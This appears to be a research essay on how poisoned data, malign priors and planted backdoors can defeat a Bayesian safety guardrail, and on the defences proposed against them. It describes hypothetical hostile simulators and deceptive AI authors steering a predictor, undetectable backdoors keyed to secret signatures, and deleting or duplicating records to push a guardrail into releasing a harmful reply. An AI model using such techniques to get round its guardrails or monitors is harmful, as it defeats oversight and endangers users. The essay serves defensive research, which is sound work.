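Theorems that bound prediction error offer limited protection. In the discussion under Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one commenter relied on a bound under which the predictor's total loss exceeds that of a good program by at most the program's length in bits. Another replied that an agent could stay well within the bound and choose when to be wrong. The arithmetic supports the reply. If the true chance of harm is 10%, a forecast of 0.1% adds about half a bit to the expected logarithmic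 loss. If the good program is 1,000 bits long, the bound leaves room for nearly 1,900 such forecasts, and one might be enough for the agent to succeed.

### Is the hostile hypothesis really short?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the most direct rebuttal. On Christiano's account, the simulated beings choose what to broadcast by sampling from worlds that are important and exploitable. Cohen and Hutter point out that a predictor could entertain the simpler hypothesis that its data come from a random world of this kind, without any beings. This hypothesis gains the same advantage from favoring those worlds, and it never leads to betrayal. They also argue that adding the beings doesn't shorten the longest part of the description, which specifies where in the world the data come from, because the beings have to pick out that location too. And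 if the version with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

A defender of Christiano could answer that "important and exploitable" is hard to spell out in code, whereas beings who evolve under physics specified in a few lines of code can work out what it means for themselves. Neither side has written the two programs and compared their lengths, so the disagreement about which is shorter rests on intuition. The beings would also need a motive. As Cohen and Hutter say, they would have to be willing to carry out the scheme despite the resources it required and without ever finding out whether it worked.

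Other objections are that the beings might be unable to control the regions that short programs read, or that beings with different aims might cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that honest hypotheses also need awkward read-out rules, and that a single simple universe might dominate any given decision.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a harder problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024). No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a program cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could study people who use a practical approximation, but a practical predictor would penalise slow programs, and a program that simulates a universe is very slow. One commenter replied that an expert on a government panel can work out how to win the government's trust without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist answered that small departures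 from an idealised model sometimes change the behaviour completely, as a thin layer of air around a wing changes how it flies.

Wyeth was sceptical at first but came to accept part of the argument. Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so a benign hypothesis needs extra bits to explain why the data reach a predictor rather than, say, a dust cloud. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers already contains much of that explanation. But the simulators' universe must also be simple, evolve life fairly quickly, have computing power to spare and contain beings who care about other universes. Each important moment that passes without interference is further evidence against the simulator hypothesis. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

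Abandoning the Solomonoff prior might not end the worry. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes an honest oracle that must forecast whether a president will be glad to have gone to war with aliens. Ordinary reasoning favours war, but if the oracle decides that it is probably in a simulation, its honest forecast depends on what the simulators will show it.

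Bengio and colleagues (2026) expect mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan to make up a small part of a broad prior, since most mechanisms don't encode the necessary coordination. This doesn't fully answer Christiano's argument, in which a short program encodes only physics and the coordination emerges later. That scenario seems remote for a neural network, which cannot simulate a universe. Agents in our world are a more practical concern, because they can write training text without guessing how a predictor will read it.

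### Predicting the text of a hostile AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of whatever its data-collection process would record. Given a prompt, the model predicts what would follow if that text had appeared. Someone might prompt it with the title of a document, dated a year from now, that gives a complete solution to AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). The model has to infer who wrote the document. People are unlikely to solve the problem in a year, so a deceptive AI that wants to manipulate its readers becomes a serious candidate for the author.

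Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that people publish such a solution within the year, and a 1 in 50,000 chance that a hostile AI publishes a fake one. If the document exists, the probability that the hostile AI wrote it is then one in six. The training data needn't contain any text by such an AI, since the model only has to assign some probability to one existing. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to seeing an exceptionally strong game of chess, which would have suggested brilliant human players in 1990 but almost certainly a computer by 2022. When they had GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, the text ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer".

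The main remedy in "Conditioning Predictive Models" is to ask the predictor for work done by humans in situations without advanced AI. The paper suggests labelling training text with its true date and web address, so that a prompt can specify a reliable source, and adding further observations, such as signed endorsements from known researchers, to rule out jokes and fiction.

They admit that these remedies have limits:

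- A label is only another observation, which someone could fake. They want developers to commit to genuine labels throughout training, a commitment that a poisoner could break for them.
- Asking about the present instead of the future doesn't remove the danger. A full solution that appeared today would be so surprising that a hidden superintelligence might be the best explanation.
- A model that predicts only what people could plausibly write now cannot show abilities beyond theirs.

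They write that without a fix, the method is safe only in worlds where hostile AI was already unlikely, so it would not reduce the overall risk.

Scientist AI has some protection here because a user can ask it whether a claim is true instead of what a document would say. Its answer still depends on the posterior weight of each explanation of the evidence.

### Asking a person when the hypotheses disagree

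A predictor that averages over its hypotheses can conceal a disagreement among them. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use the disagreement as a signal to ask for help. Their system learns to imitate a human demonstrator. At each step:

1. It ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by posterior weight.
2. It keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
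3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, it hands the decision to the demonstrator and learns from the choice.

Suppose the chatbot company replaces its guardrail with an imitator of a careful doctor. One leading hypothesis gives a 90% chance that the doctor would release a reply, and another gives 20%. The imitator releases the reply with probability 20%, withholds it with probability 10%, and asks the doctor with probability 70%. If the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the doctor would, so a hostile hypothesis can cause extra questions but cannot force an action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that the questions become rare over time.

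The true hypothesis therefore has to keep enough weight to stay in the set. When the data really come from the true hypothesis, the chance that its posterior weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. Designers who want to be 99% confident that it stays in the set can set α to 1% of its prior weight. If that prior weight is one in a million, α has to be one in a hundred million, which lets in many more hypotheses and leads to many more questions.

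Asking for help has a formal guarantee, but exact versions remain computationally intractable. Penalising an agent for straying from an ordinary Bayesian imitator takes less compute. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found this unreliable.

### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to guardrails. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm under each plausible hypothesis and uses the highest estimate. Suppose one plausible hypothesis has 95% of the weight and gives a 1% chance of harm, and another has 5% of the weight and gives a 30% chance. The weighted average is 2.45%, so a guardrail that uses the average with a 5% threshold releases the reply. The cautious guardrail uses the 30% estimate and withholds it.

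If the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the highest probability given by any hypothesis in the set. For data that may depend on earlier data, the paper uses the same kind of set and the same condition on α. For independent records from a fixed source, it relies on the posterior concentrating on the true hypothesis as records accumulate.

Poisoned data can break the condition in either defence, because the guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis generated the records. If the earlier "risky" and "mild" hypotheses (harm in 10% and 1% of cases) again start at equal weight, each invented harmless report multiplies the odds on "risky" by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. If α is 1%, 49 such reports push "risky", the true hypothesis, out of the set. Lowering α to one in a million makes the guardrail 10,000 times more inclusive, but the saboteur then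 needs only 96 more reports, or 145 in total.

A prior that allows for tampering helps here too. The hypothesis that the replies are risky and someone is inventing reports predicts the invented reports, so a small enough α keeps it in the set. But the hypothesis that the replies are mild and the reports are honest may predict much the same file. More reports from the same staff could not show which is true, and the guardrail might keep withholding harmless replies indefinitely. Deferral can also fail because of the person who answers. If the company sends the questions to its support staff, they can approve the replies.

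### Would a hostile explanation make the predictor cautious?

In Appendix C.3 of the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because conditioning on data gives it no objective. If a malicious explanation came to dominate the posterior, they expect that users would find it by asking for the predictor's explanations. They also expect that the system would become more cautious, because a posterior that models a malicious agent well will predict the harm that agent causes, and the guardrail will then withhold more answers.

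This works for malicious agents inside the world a hypothesis describes. If the posterior favours the theory that support staff are hiding injuries, the predictor will predict more injuries than the file shows. A theory that a hostile AI wrote a document should likewise raise the estimated harm from following the document's advice.

It doesn't work for the agents in Christiano's argument, who control what their hypothesis predicts. The hostile hypothesis in the earlier table puts the chance of harm at zero because its agents want the reply released. The harm would happen in our world, and the hypothesis doesn't have to represent it. Giving this hypothesis more weight makes the guardrail less cautious.

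Asking for explanations might still expose the agents if one of the explanations was "we are in a simulation". But with only half the posterior weight, the hostile hypothesis brings the estimate down to the 5% threshold, and the other half would still support an innocent explanation. Appendix C.3 treats any remaining danger as the trained network departing from the posterior, the kind of error Theorem 5.26 addresses. In this case, the network could match the posterior exactly and still release the reply.

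The worst-plausible-hypothesis rule works better in this case. As long as the honest hypothesis stays in the plausible set, its 10% estimate is enough to make the guardrail withhold the reply, however much weight the hostile hypothesis has gained.

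## How much corrupted data a learner can withstand

Both of those defences fail once invented reports push the true hypothesis out of the plausible set. Some other learner might withstand more corrupted data. Since 1985, when Leslie Valiant added an adversary to his model of learning from examples, learning theorists have studied how much more. In that model, a learner receives labelled cases, such as replies marked "harmful" or "harmless", and outputs a rule for labelling new ones. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the same source.

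### What the adversary sees and controls

Random label errors are fairly easy to withstand. If every label flips with the same probability η, and η is below one half, the true rule still fits the labels better on average than any other, so a learner that picks the best-fitting rule succeeds with enough data. It needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data as it would with correct labels, or 25 times as much if 40% of the labels are wrong.

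Adversaries do more damage than random errors do because they can concentrate their false records. The standard models differ in what the adversary knows and who chooses which records to corrupt.

| Model | What the adversary sees | What the adversary controls |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | How clean records arise, but not the actual file | A fixed source of bad records, which supplies each record with probability η |
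| Malicious noise | The true rule and all earlier records | The full content of each record that a biased coin hands over, with probability η |
| Nasty noise, or strong contamination | The true rule and the whole clean file | Which records to replace, up to about a fraction η, and what to put there |
| Targeted poisoning | The whole clean file, the test case and its correct answer | Which records to replace, up to a fraction η, and what to put there |

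Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses "poisoning" only for adversaries who have a budget and choose their records. By that standard the support staff are poisoners, because they look through the file and pick out the harmful reports.

It sometimes matters a great deal whether the adversary can choose which records to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models for learners that run in a reasonable time. If a learner must work for any distribution of cases, one that tolerates malicious noise can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise, with about η more error. But for learners built for one known distribution, the tolerable rates can differ by an arbitrarily large factor. This second result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist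 (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse).

### The Kearns–Li limit

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that no learner can guarantee an error below e once the rate of malicious noise reaches e/(1 + e). Diochnos gives a short version of the proof that uses only two rules.

Suppose that 5% of the chatbot's replies are about taking sleeping pills with alcohol, and that the learner can't distinguish these replies from one another. Rule A labels them harmful, rule B labels them harmless, and the two rules label all other replies the same way. The learner has to choose the correct rule to get an error below 5%.

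The adversary submits an alcohol record with the wrong label whenever the coin allows. The learner receives correctly labelled alcohol records at a rate of (1 − η)e and wrongly labelled ones at a rate of η. These rates are equal when η = e/(1 + e), which for e = 5% is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. Out of 10,000 records, about 9,048 then concern other subjects, 476 label the alcohol replies harmful, and 476 label them harmless. The file looks the same whichever rule is true, so a learner that usually picks A when A is true will also usually pick A when B is true, and more data won't help. An adversary with a higher rate can do the same by submitting honest records with the surplus.

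The more accurate the learner must be, the lower the limit. An error below 1% requires a malicious rate below 0.99%, and for an error below one in a thousand, the limit is just under one in a thousand. Learners can roughly achieve this limit. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports that Kearns and Li showed that finding a rule that fits most of the records is enough if the malicious rate is at most some constant multiple of the allowed error, e.

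A pure predictor has an advantage here because it can answer with a probability instead of committing to a rule. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that learners whose rules can answer at random can reduce the error under malicious noise to ½ · η/(1 − η), half the best achievable with fixed rules. In the example, the learner would call the alcohol replies harmful half the time and have an error of 2.5%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold is safer still, because it would withhold all of these replies at an estimate of 50%. The adversary would make the chatbot less useful but wouldn't get a dangerous reply through.

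This protection disappears if the adversary can choose which records to corrupt. In a clean file of 10,000 records, about 500 would concern alcohol. An adversary who may replace any 5% of the file can relabel all 500, and every record about alcohol then supports the wrong rule.

Blanc also found that under nasty noise the best achievable error is 1.5η for a learner that must handle any distribution of cases, but only η for one that knows the distribution. A trustworthy sample of unlabelled cases is enough to learn the distribution. The chatbot company could take one from its server logs, which the support staff don't write.

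### Estimation with a corrupted minority or majority

Robust statistics deals with the related problem of estimating a quantity from corrupted data. Suppose a sleeping pill leaves users unfit to drive for 8 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1 hour, and a competitor plants false reports of 1,000 hours that make up 10% of the data. The mean jumps to 107 hours, while the median moves only to about 8.14. Collecting more reports does not remove the remaining 0.14-hour error if the same fraction are false. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) notes that under Huber or strong contamination, the error always stays above some positive function of the outlier fraction.

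The small shifts add up across many measurements. If the competitor's reports are extreme in each of 10,000 measurements, taking the median of each one separately leaves a combined error of about 14 standard deviations. Researchers did not find efficient methods for handling many measurements together until 2016.

Robust estimation helps less when a guardrail learns from yes-or-no records of rare harm. A false "no harm" looks exactly like a true one, so there are no outliers to discard. If one user in ten comes to harm, an adversary who can alter 10% of the records can erase every record of harm. An error of a few percentage points may be tolerable in an estimate of an average, but it can be as large as the whole risk a guardrail is supposed to measure.

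When most of the data is corrupt, no method can guarantee a single good answer. Suppose only 20% of the driving reports are genuine. The adversary can arrange the rest so that the file has five equally large clusters, around 2, 4, 6, 8 and 24 hours, and nothing in it reveals which is real. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) therefore lets the learner output a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. It works because false data that would shift an answer far has to look different from the genuine data, so the learner can separate it into its own cluster.

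A longer list can make its best candidate more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) covers the case where the genuine data follow a bell curve with known spread in every direction. If a fraction α of the data is genuine, a list of exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²)) candidates is enough for one of them to be within ε of the true mean. Halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent, so this list length grows quickly as the required accuracy increases.

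A cautious guardrail could act on the strictest answer on the list, here 24 hours. That is safe, but it lets any adversary with their own cluster make the guardrail as strict as they like. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant instead suggest using a small amount of verified data to choose from the list. A few driving tests in a clinic would easily distinguish 8 hours from 24.

### Certificates from voting

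These guarantees describe a learner's performance overall. A certified defence instead attaches a number to each answer, stating how many training records an adversary would have to change to alter it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get this number from a vote:

1. A fixed formula assigns each record to one of k partitions, using only the record's own content.
2. The designers train a separate classifier on each partition.
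3. The classifiers vote on each new case, and the most popular answer wins.

Inserting or deleting a record changes one partition, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose the chatbot company trains 50 classifiers, and 36 vote to withhold a reply while 14 vote to release it. The gap is 22 votes, and each switched vote narrows it by two. After 11 insertions or deletions, the worst possible result is a 25 to 25 tie, and the reply is still withheld if ties count as "withhold".

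| Votes to withhold | Votes to release | Answer | Insertions or deletions tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | withhold | 25 |
| 36 | 14 | withhold | 11 |
| 26 | 24 | withhold | 1 |
| 14 | 36 | release | 10 |

Editing a report counts as a deletion plus an insertion, since the edited version may land in a different partition. The 36–14 vote therefore tolerates only 5 edits, or one report in a thousand if the file holds 5,000.

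With more partitions, an adversary has to overturn more votes, but each classifier learns from fewer records. How much this weakens the classifiers depends heavily on how hard the task is. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training photographs of animals and vehicles, the figure was nine. If the adversary can change only labels, every classifier can also learn from all the images without their labels, and the CIFAR-10 figure rises to over 300 changed labels.

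Later refinements have helped moderately. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) raised the certified share of test images by up to 4.77 percentage points. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading answers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the approach to generated text and argues that voting resists practical attacks far better than its worst-case certificates guarantee.

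A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. A classifier that releases every reply, for example, is perfectly stable. Partitioning can itself produce stable wrong answers when evidence of harm is rare. If only 2 of the 5,000 reports record an injury from sleeping pills, at most 2 of the 50 classifiers learn from one. The other 48 may well vote to release the reply, and the company would get a certified wrong answer even though no one had tampered with the file.

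Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, certify correctness instead. Suppose one of the rules the learner can choose from labels every clean record correctly, and an adversary has corrupted at most 2% of the records. That rule must still fit at least 98% of them. The learner considers every rule that fits that well. If they all agree about a reply, their answer must be right, because the correct rule is among them. If they disagree, the learner gives no guarantee. Balcan and colleagues proved that no other learner could safely guarantee its answers in more cases than this learner does.

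This resembles the worst-plausible-hypothesis guardrail, but a corruption budget, instead of posterior weight, determines which rules are in the set. Invented reports cannot remove the true rule until they exceed the budget. The company still has to guess that budget. Real harm is also partly a matter of chance, so no rule fits even a clean file perfectly. For such cases, Balcan and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that a confident answer is wrong only if every low-error rule would have been wrong too.

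### One targeted question

A guardrail with a low average error can still be wrong about a particular question. If one reply in 10,000 concerns a certain drug, always being wrong about that drug raises the guardrail's average error by only 0.01 percentage points. An adversary who cares only about that drug can use all the data they are able to corrupt to target it.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that when some rule in the learner's set is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error is proportional to dη. Here d is the set's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest group of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the learner is.

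For example, suppose the company has 5,000 reports, 100 on each of 50 drugs, and each drug could be harmful or harmless independently of the others. Then d is 50. An adversary who may alter 1% of the file can change 50 reports. If the adversary doesn't know the question in advance, it can use them to split the evidence evenly for one drug, which affects 2% of questions. If it does know, it can do this to whichever drug the question concerns, so the learner has to guess every time. The product dη is 0.5 here, although η is only 0.01.

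Hanneke and colleagues reach the optimal rate, up to a constant factor, by splitting the data into groups and taking a vote across them. Their method would divide the 5,000 reports into 350 groups of about 14, so 50 altered reports could affect at most a seventh of the groups. But with 50 drugs, most groups would contain nothing about the drug in question. The vote would be reliable if there were only three drugs, because 14 reports would usually cover all of them.

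Corrupted data does more damage when outcomes are partly random, as injuries are. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, found that the best achievable excess error is then about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 1 and η = 1%, that is on the order of 10 percentage points instead of 1. The learner also has to use randomness. A deterministic learner might predict harm whenever more than half the reports record it. If the reports are evenly split, an adversary who knows how the next case will turn out can make the prediction wrong by altering a few of them. A randomised learner can change its probability of predicting harm gradually as the reports change, so a few alterations gain the adversary little. This works even if the adversary can see the learner's random numbers.

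A predictor's probability estimates also shift gradually, but a guardrail turns them into yes-or-no decisions using a 5% threshold. Replies with estimates close to that threshold are therefore the easiest to attack.

An adversary may be able to cause errors without adding any false records. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies adversaries who can only add correctly labelled cases. In one of its examples, cases are points on a line, every point is in fact negative, and the learner assumes that the positive points form a single interval. The learner picks the longest interval consistent with its records, which is the widest gap between known negatives. With many records, this gap is short and the average error is tiny. But an adversary can choose any point not in the records and add true negatives elsewhere until the gap around that point is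 the widest, so that the learner wrongly labels it positive.

A learner that outputs the shortest consistent interval fits the records equally well and is almost immune. How a learner fills the gaps in its data can therefore matter as much as whether the data is true. As with duplicated reports, there would be nothing for contextualization to flag. High accuracy doesn't protect a learner either. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody observed in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021) that more accurate methods might be more vulnerable to targeted attacks, based on experiments on real datasets.

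### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

So far the adversary has only supplied data. Suppose the chatbot company instead pays an outside firm to train its guardrail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can use a secret key to slightly alter almost any input so that the model gives whatever output the trainer wants. They gave two kinds of construction for such backdoors.

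The more general backdoor works for any classifier. The trainer adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in fine details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, and the output changes when the signature is valid. Nobody can forge signatures without the key, so a tester who can only run the model will never find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained model. Someone who can read the model's code might still notice the check.

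In the other kind, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, an auditor cannot efficiently tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proofs rely on problems that cryptographers believe are hard, including one on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and they cover only networks with one hidden layer.

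This affects the Scientist AI argument through the predictor's initialisation rather than its data. Theorem 5.26 starts from ν₀, the distribution of predictors at random initialisation. A trainer who chooses the supposedly random numbers replaces ν₀ with another distribution, and the bound does not cover the result unless someone recalculates it. If similar backdoors are possible in the networks that LawZero would use, somebody would have to verify the source of the randomness as well as the dataset and the finished predictor.

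The theoretical paper *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs a backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a very different one with almost the same output. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to 100, even a test with unlimited computing power can do only about one percentage point better than chance at recognising a backdoored network, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper also reports that, in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can find altered inputs at least as effective as the trainer's.

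Support staff who only supply labels have much less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a trigger can enter a model through labels only if the training procedure can learn the trigger from them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. The result assumes that the defender can get representative examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which may be the hardest part in practice. It also does not cover adversaries who tailor the training inputs, as well as the labels, to a secret key.

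### Defending without detecting

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose the true answer f(x) is a linear function and numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. To find f(x) for a suspicious input x, the defender picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these inputs is equally likely to be anywhere on the clock, so the adversary cannot have prepared for them. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, both outputs are right at least 98% of the time, and the majority result over several values of r is almost certain to be right.

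Adding small amounts of noise to x would be much weaker, because a trainer who wants to corrupt the answer at x can also corrupt the answers at all nearby points. The random-question method avoids this, but it works only if the correct labels have a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved versions for labels that are close to linear functions, to polynomials, or to functions largely determined by a few simple periodic patterns. These versions require no assumptions about the suspect model. Nobody has shown that the harm done by chatbot replies has such a structure, and it seems unlikely that it does.

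Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, require only that the defender recognise a trigger when it arrives. In their game, the attacker picks an honest function, and a trigger input is then chosen at random. The attacker replaces the function with one that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender might have no way to tell the two cases apart.

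With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, so a sufficiently rare backdoor is easy to recognise. The defender relearns the function from small samples of its own behaviour, which usually miss the altered inputs, and checks whether a majority of the relearned versions disagree with the function's answer on the input in question. With realistic computing power, this works for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently, though some classes may be easier to defend than to learn.

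However, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size if certain cryptographic tools exist, chiefly a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what it computes. A large neural network can represent very complicated programs, but ordinary training may produce only ones that are easier to defend. The theorems do not settle whether a trained guardrail is one of these easier programs.

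## Steering a Bayesian posterior with chosen records

Anyone who has the records and the model can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each record contributes to the posterior. In a posterior attraction attack, the attacker chooses a target posterior and uses this knowledge to pick a few genuine records to delete or duplicate, which moves the posterior towards the target without adding any false records.

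### Weights on true records

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, describe an attack as a list of whole-number weights, one for each record. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone, and 3 makes it appear three times. Let θ stand for the unknown quantities, p(θ) for the prior, and p(xᵢ | θ) for the probability that θ gives to record i. The attacked posterior is then

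p_w(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(θ) × p(x₁ | θ)^w₁ × … × p(xₙ | θ)^wₙ / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The attacker has a budget, B, for the total number of deletions and extra copies, and a limit on how often any one record may appear.

In the sleeping-pill file, each harmful report multiplies the odds on "risky" by 10, and each harmless report divides them by 1.1. Deleting one harmful report therefore lowers the odds as much as adding about 24 copies of harmless ones. With a budget of one, the best attack lowers the estimated harm from 9.5% to 6.8%, and the guardrail still withholds the reply. With a budget of two, the attacker can delete both harmful reports, and the guardrail releases the reply.

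Larger datasets can be much easier to manipulate than this one. Carreau and colleagues reanalysed a Mexican trial that randomly assigned 16,560 businesses to receive microcredit or not. With the real data, the estimated average effect on profits was −4.71, and the 95% credible interval (a range containing 95% of the posterior probability) just included zero. After 20 deletions and duplications, affecting 0.12% of the data, the estimate was +6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who had seen no case for expanding the programme would now see evidence that it raises profits.

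An attack can also change one conclusion and leave others almost unchanged. In data on 404 houses, manipulating about 7% of the records cut the estimated effect of an extra room on price from 3.2 to 0.8, while the estimated effect of a house's age hardly changed. An analyst who checked whether the other results looked normal might not notice the attack.

Carreau and colleagues required the attacker to specify a complete target posterior, including quantities they didn't care about. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) later removed this requirement. Its attacker can target a few posterior averages, or target a decision directly. Since a Bayesian decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected utility, the attacker only has to push the difference between two expected utilities past zero.

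One test used a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. A hypothetical regulator must decide whether to order remediation for a new home in Lake County. Remediation costs 2,000, and the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the regulator should order remediation. A developer who wants to avoid the order deletes seven homes from the survey. The expected health cost drops to 1,976, so the regulator's best decision is now to do nothing.

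None of the seven homes was in Lake County. The model estimates each county's radon level partly from patterns shared across counties, so deletions elsewhere affect the Lake County estimate. Bengio's team wants the Scientist AI predictor to apply what it learns about one subject to others, so deleting records about one subject could also change its answers about another. An auditor who checked only the reports about one drug might miss deletions of other records that changed the estimate for that drug.

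Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because its margin was small, so seven deletions may be unusually few. In another experiment, they used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse, where more frequent flooding is linked to higher zinc levels. Deleting 20 samples moved the estimated effect from 0.42 (credible interval 0.18 to 0.66) to 0.05 (−0.21 to 0.30). The deleted samples included more than the obvious outliers, and a simpler attack that scored each sample separately and deleted the 20 that most supported the link worked markedly less well.

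Naveiro and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood (the probability each hypothesis gives to the records), as well as the decision-maker's utility function if the target is a decision. The attacker may not need the exact prior when there is plenty of data, since Carreau and colleagues found that attacks on the housing data used similar records under two different priors. The likelihood would be much harder to obtain for a neural network trained on natural-language records, and all these experiments used small statistical models. But the chatbot company's support staff can see which reports to delete without any mathematics.

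### When every remaining record is true

Contextualization, which labels each claim with its source, does little against deletion or duplication, because every remaining record is true. The labels should help somewhat with exact copies, since three records of the same complaint from the same minute are easy to recognise as one event. But staff can resubmit the complaint on three different days, making all three records accurate. Carreau and colleagues also warn against relying on removing duplicates, because real datasets contain genuine duplicates and because their attack still works with deletions alone, which are far harder to detect.

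Carreau and colleagues call their victim an "oblivious" Bayesian because its prior and likelihood leave out the possibility of an adversary. A less oblivious predictor could include the hypothesis that staff delete every harmful report. Suppose it gives this hypothesis a prior probability of 5% and sees the sleeping-pill file with 18 harmless reports and no harmful ones. Its estimate of harm is 2.7%, barely above the oblivious predictor's 2.4%. The probability of deletion rises only to about 10%, because honest staff would probably produce the same file if the replies were mild. Serial numbers would help more, since two missing numbers in a file of 20 would need an explanation.

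### Five sources that agree

Contextualization was designed for unreliable claims, so an attacker who invents sources tests it more fairly than one who deletes records. Suppose the predictor initially assigns a 1% probability to the claim that a certain sleeping pill is safe to take with alcohol. Five health websites then publish the claim. Each site would publish it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false.

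If the predictor treats the sites as independent, each assertion multiplies the odds by 3, so all five multiply them by 243. This raises the odds from 1:99 to 243:99, and the predictor now gives the claim a probability of about 71%. Contextualization has still worked as intended, in that every record is an accurate report of what a website said.

Now suppose the predictor allows a 1% prior chance that one person controls all five sites and would have them assert the claim whether or not it is true. Then:

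- If the claim is true, the probability of five assertions is 0.99 × 0.6⁵ + 0.01, or 0.0870.
- If it is false, the probability is 0.99 × 0.2⁵ + 0.01, or 0.0103.

The assertions now multiply the odds by only 8.4, which raises the claim's probability to about 8%. The predictor also becomes 90% confident that the sites are coordinated, because five independent sites would rarely all assert something so unlikely to be true.

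| Prior chance of coordination | Probability of coordination after five assertions | Probability of the claim after five assertions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 70% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 8% |

If the prior probability of coordination between sites is 1%, adding more sites that repeat the claim backfires. Ten unanimous sites would bring the claim's probability to only 1.6%, which supports the LawZero team's argument that an internet full of flat-Earth claims would not mislead a contextualized predictor. But if the prior probability of coordination is 1 in 100,000, ten sites raise the claim's probability to 86%.

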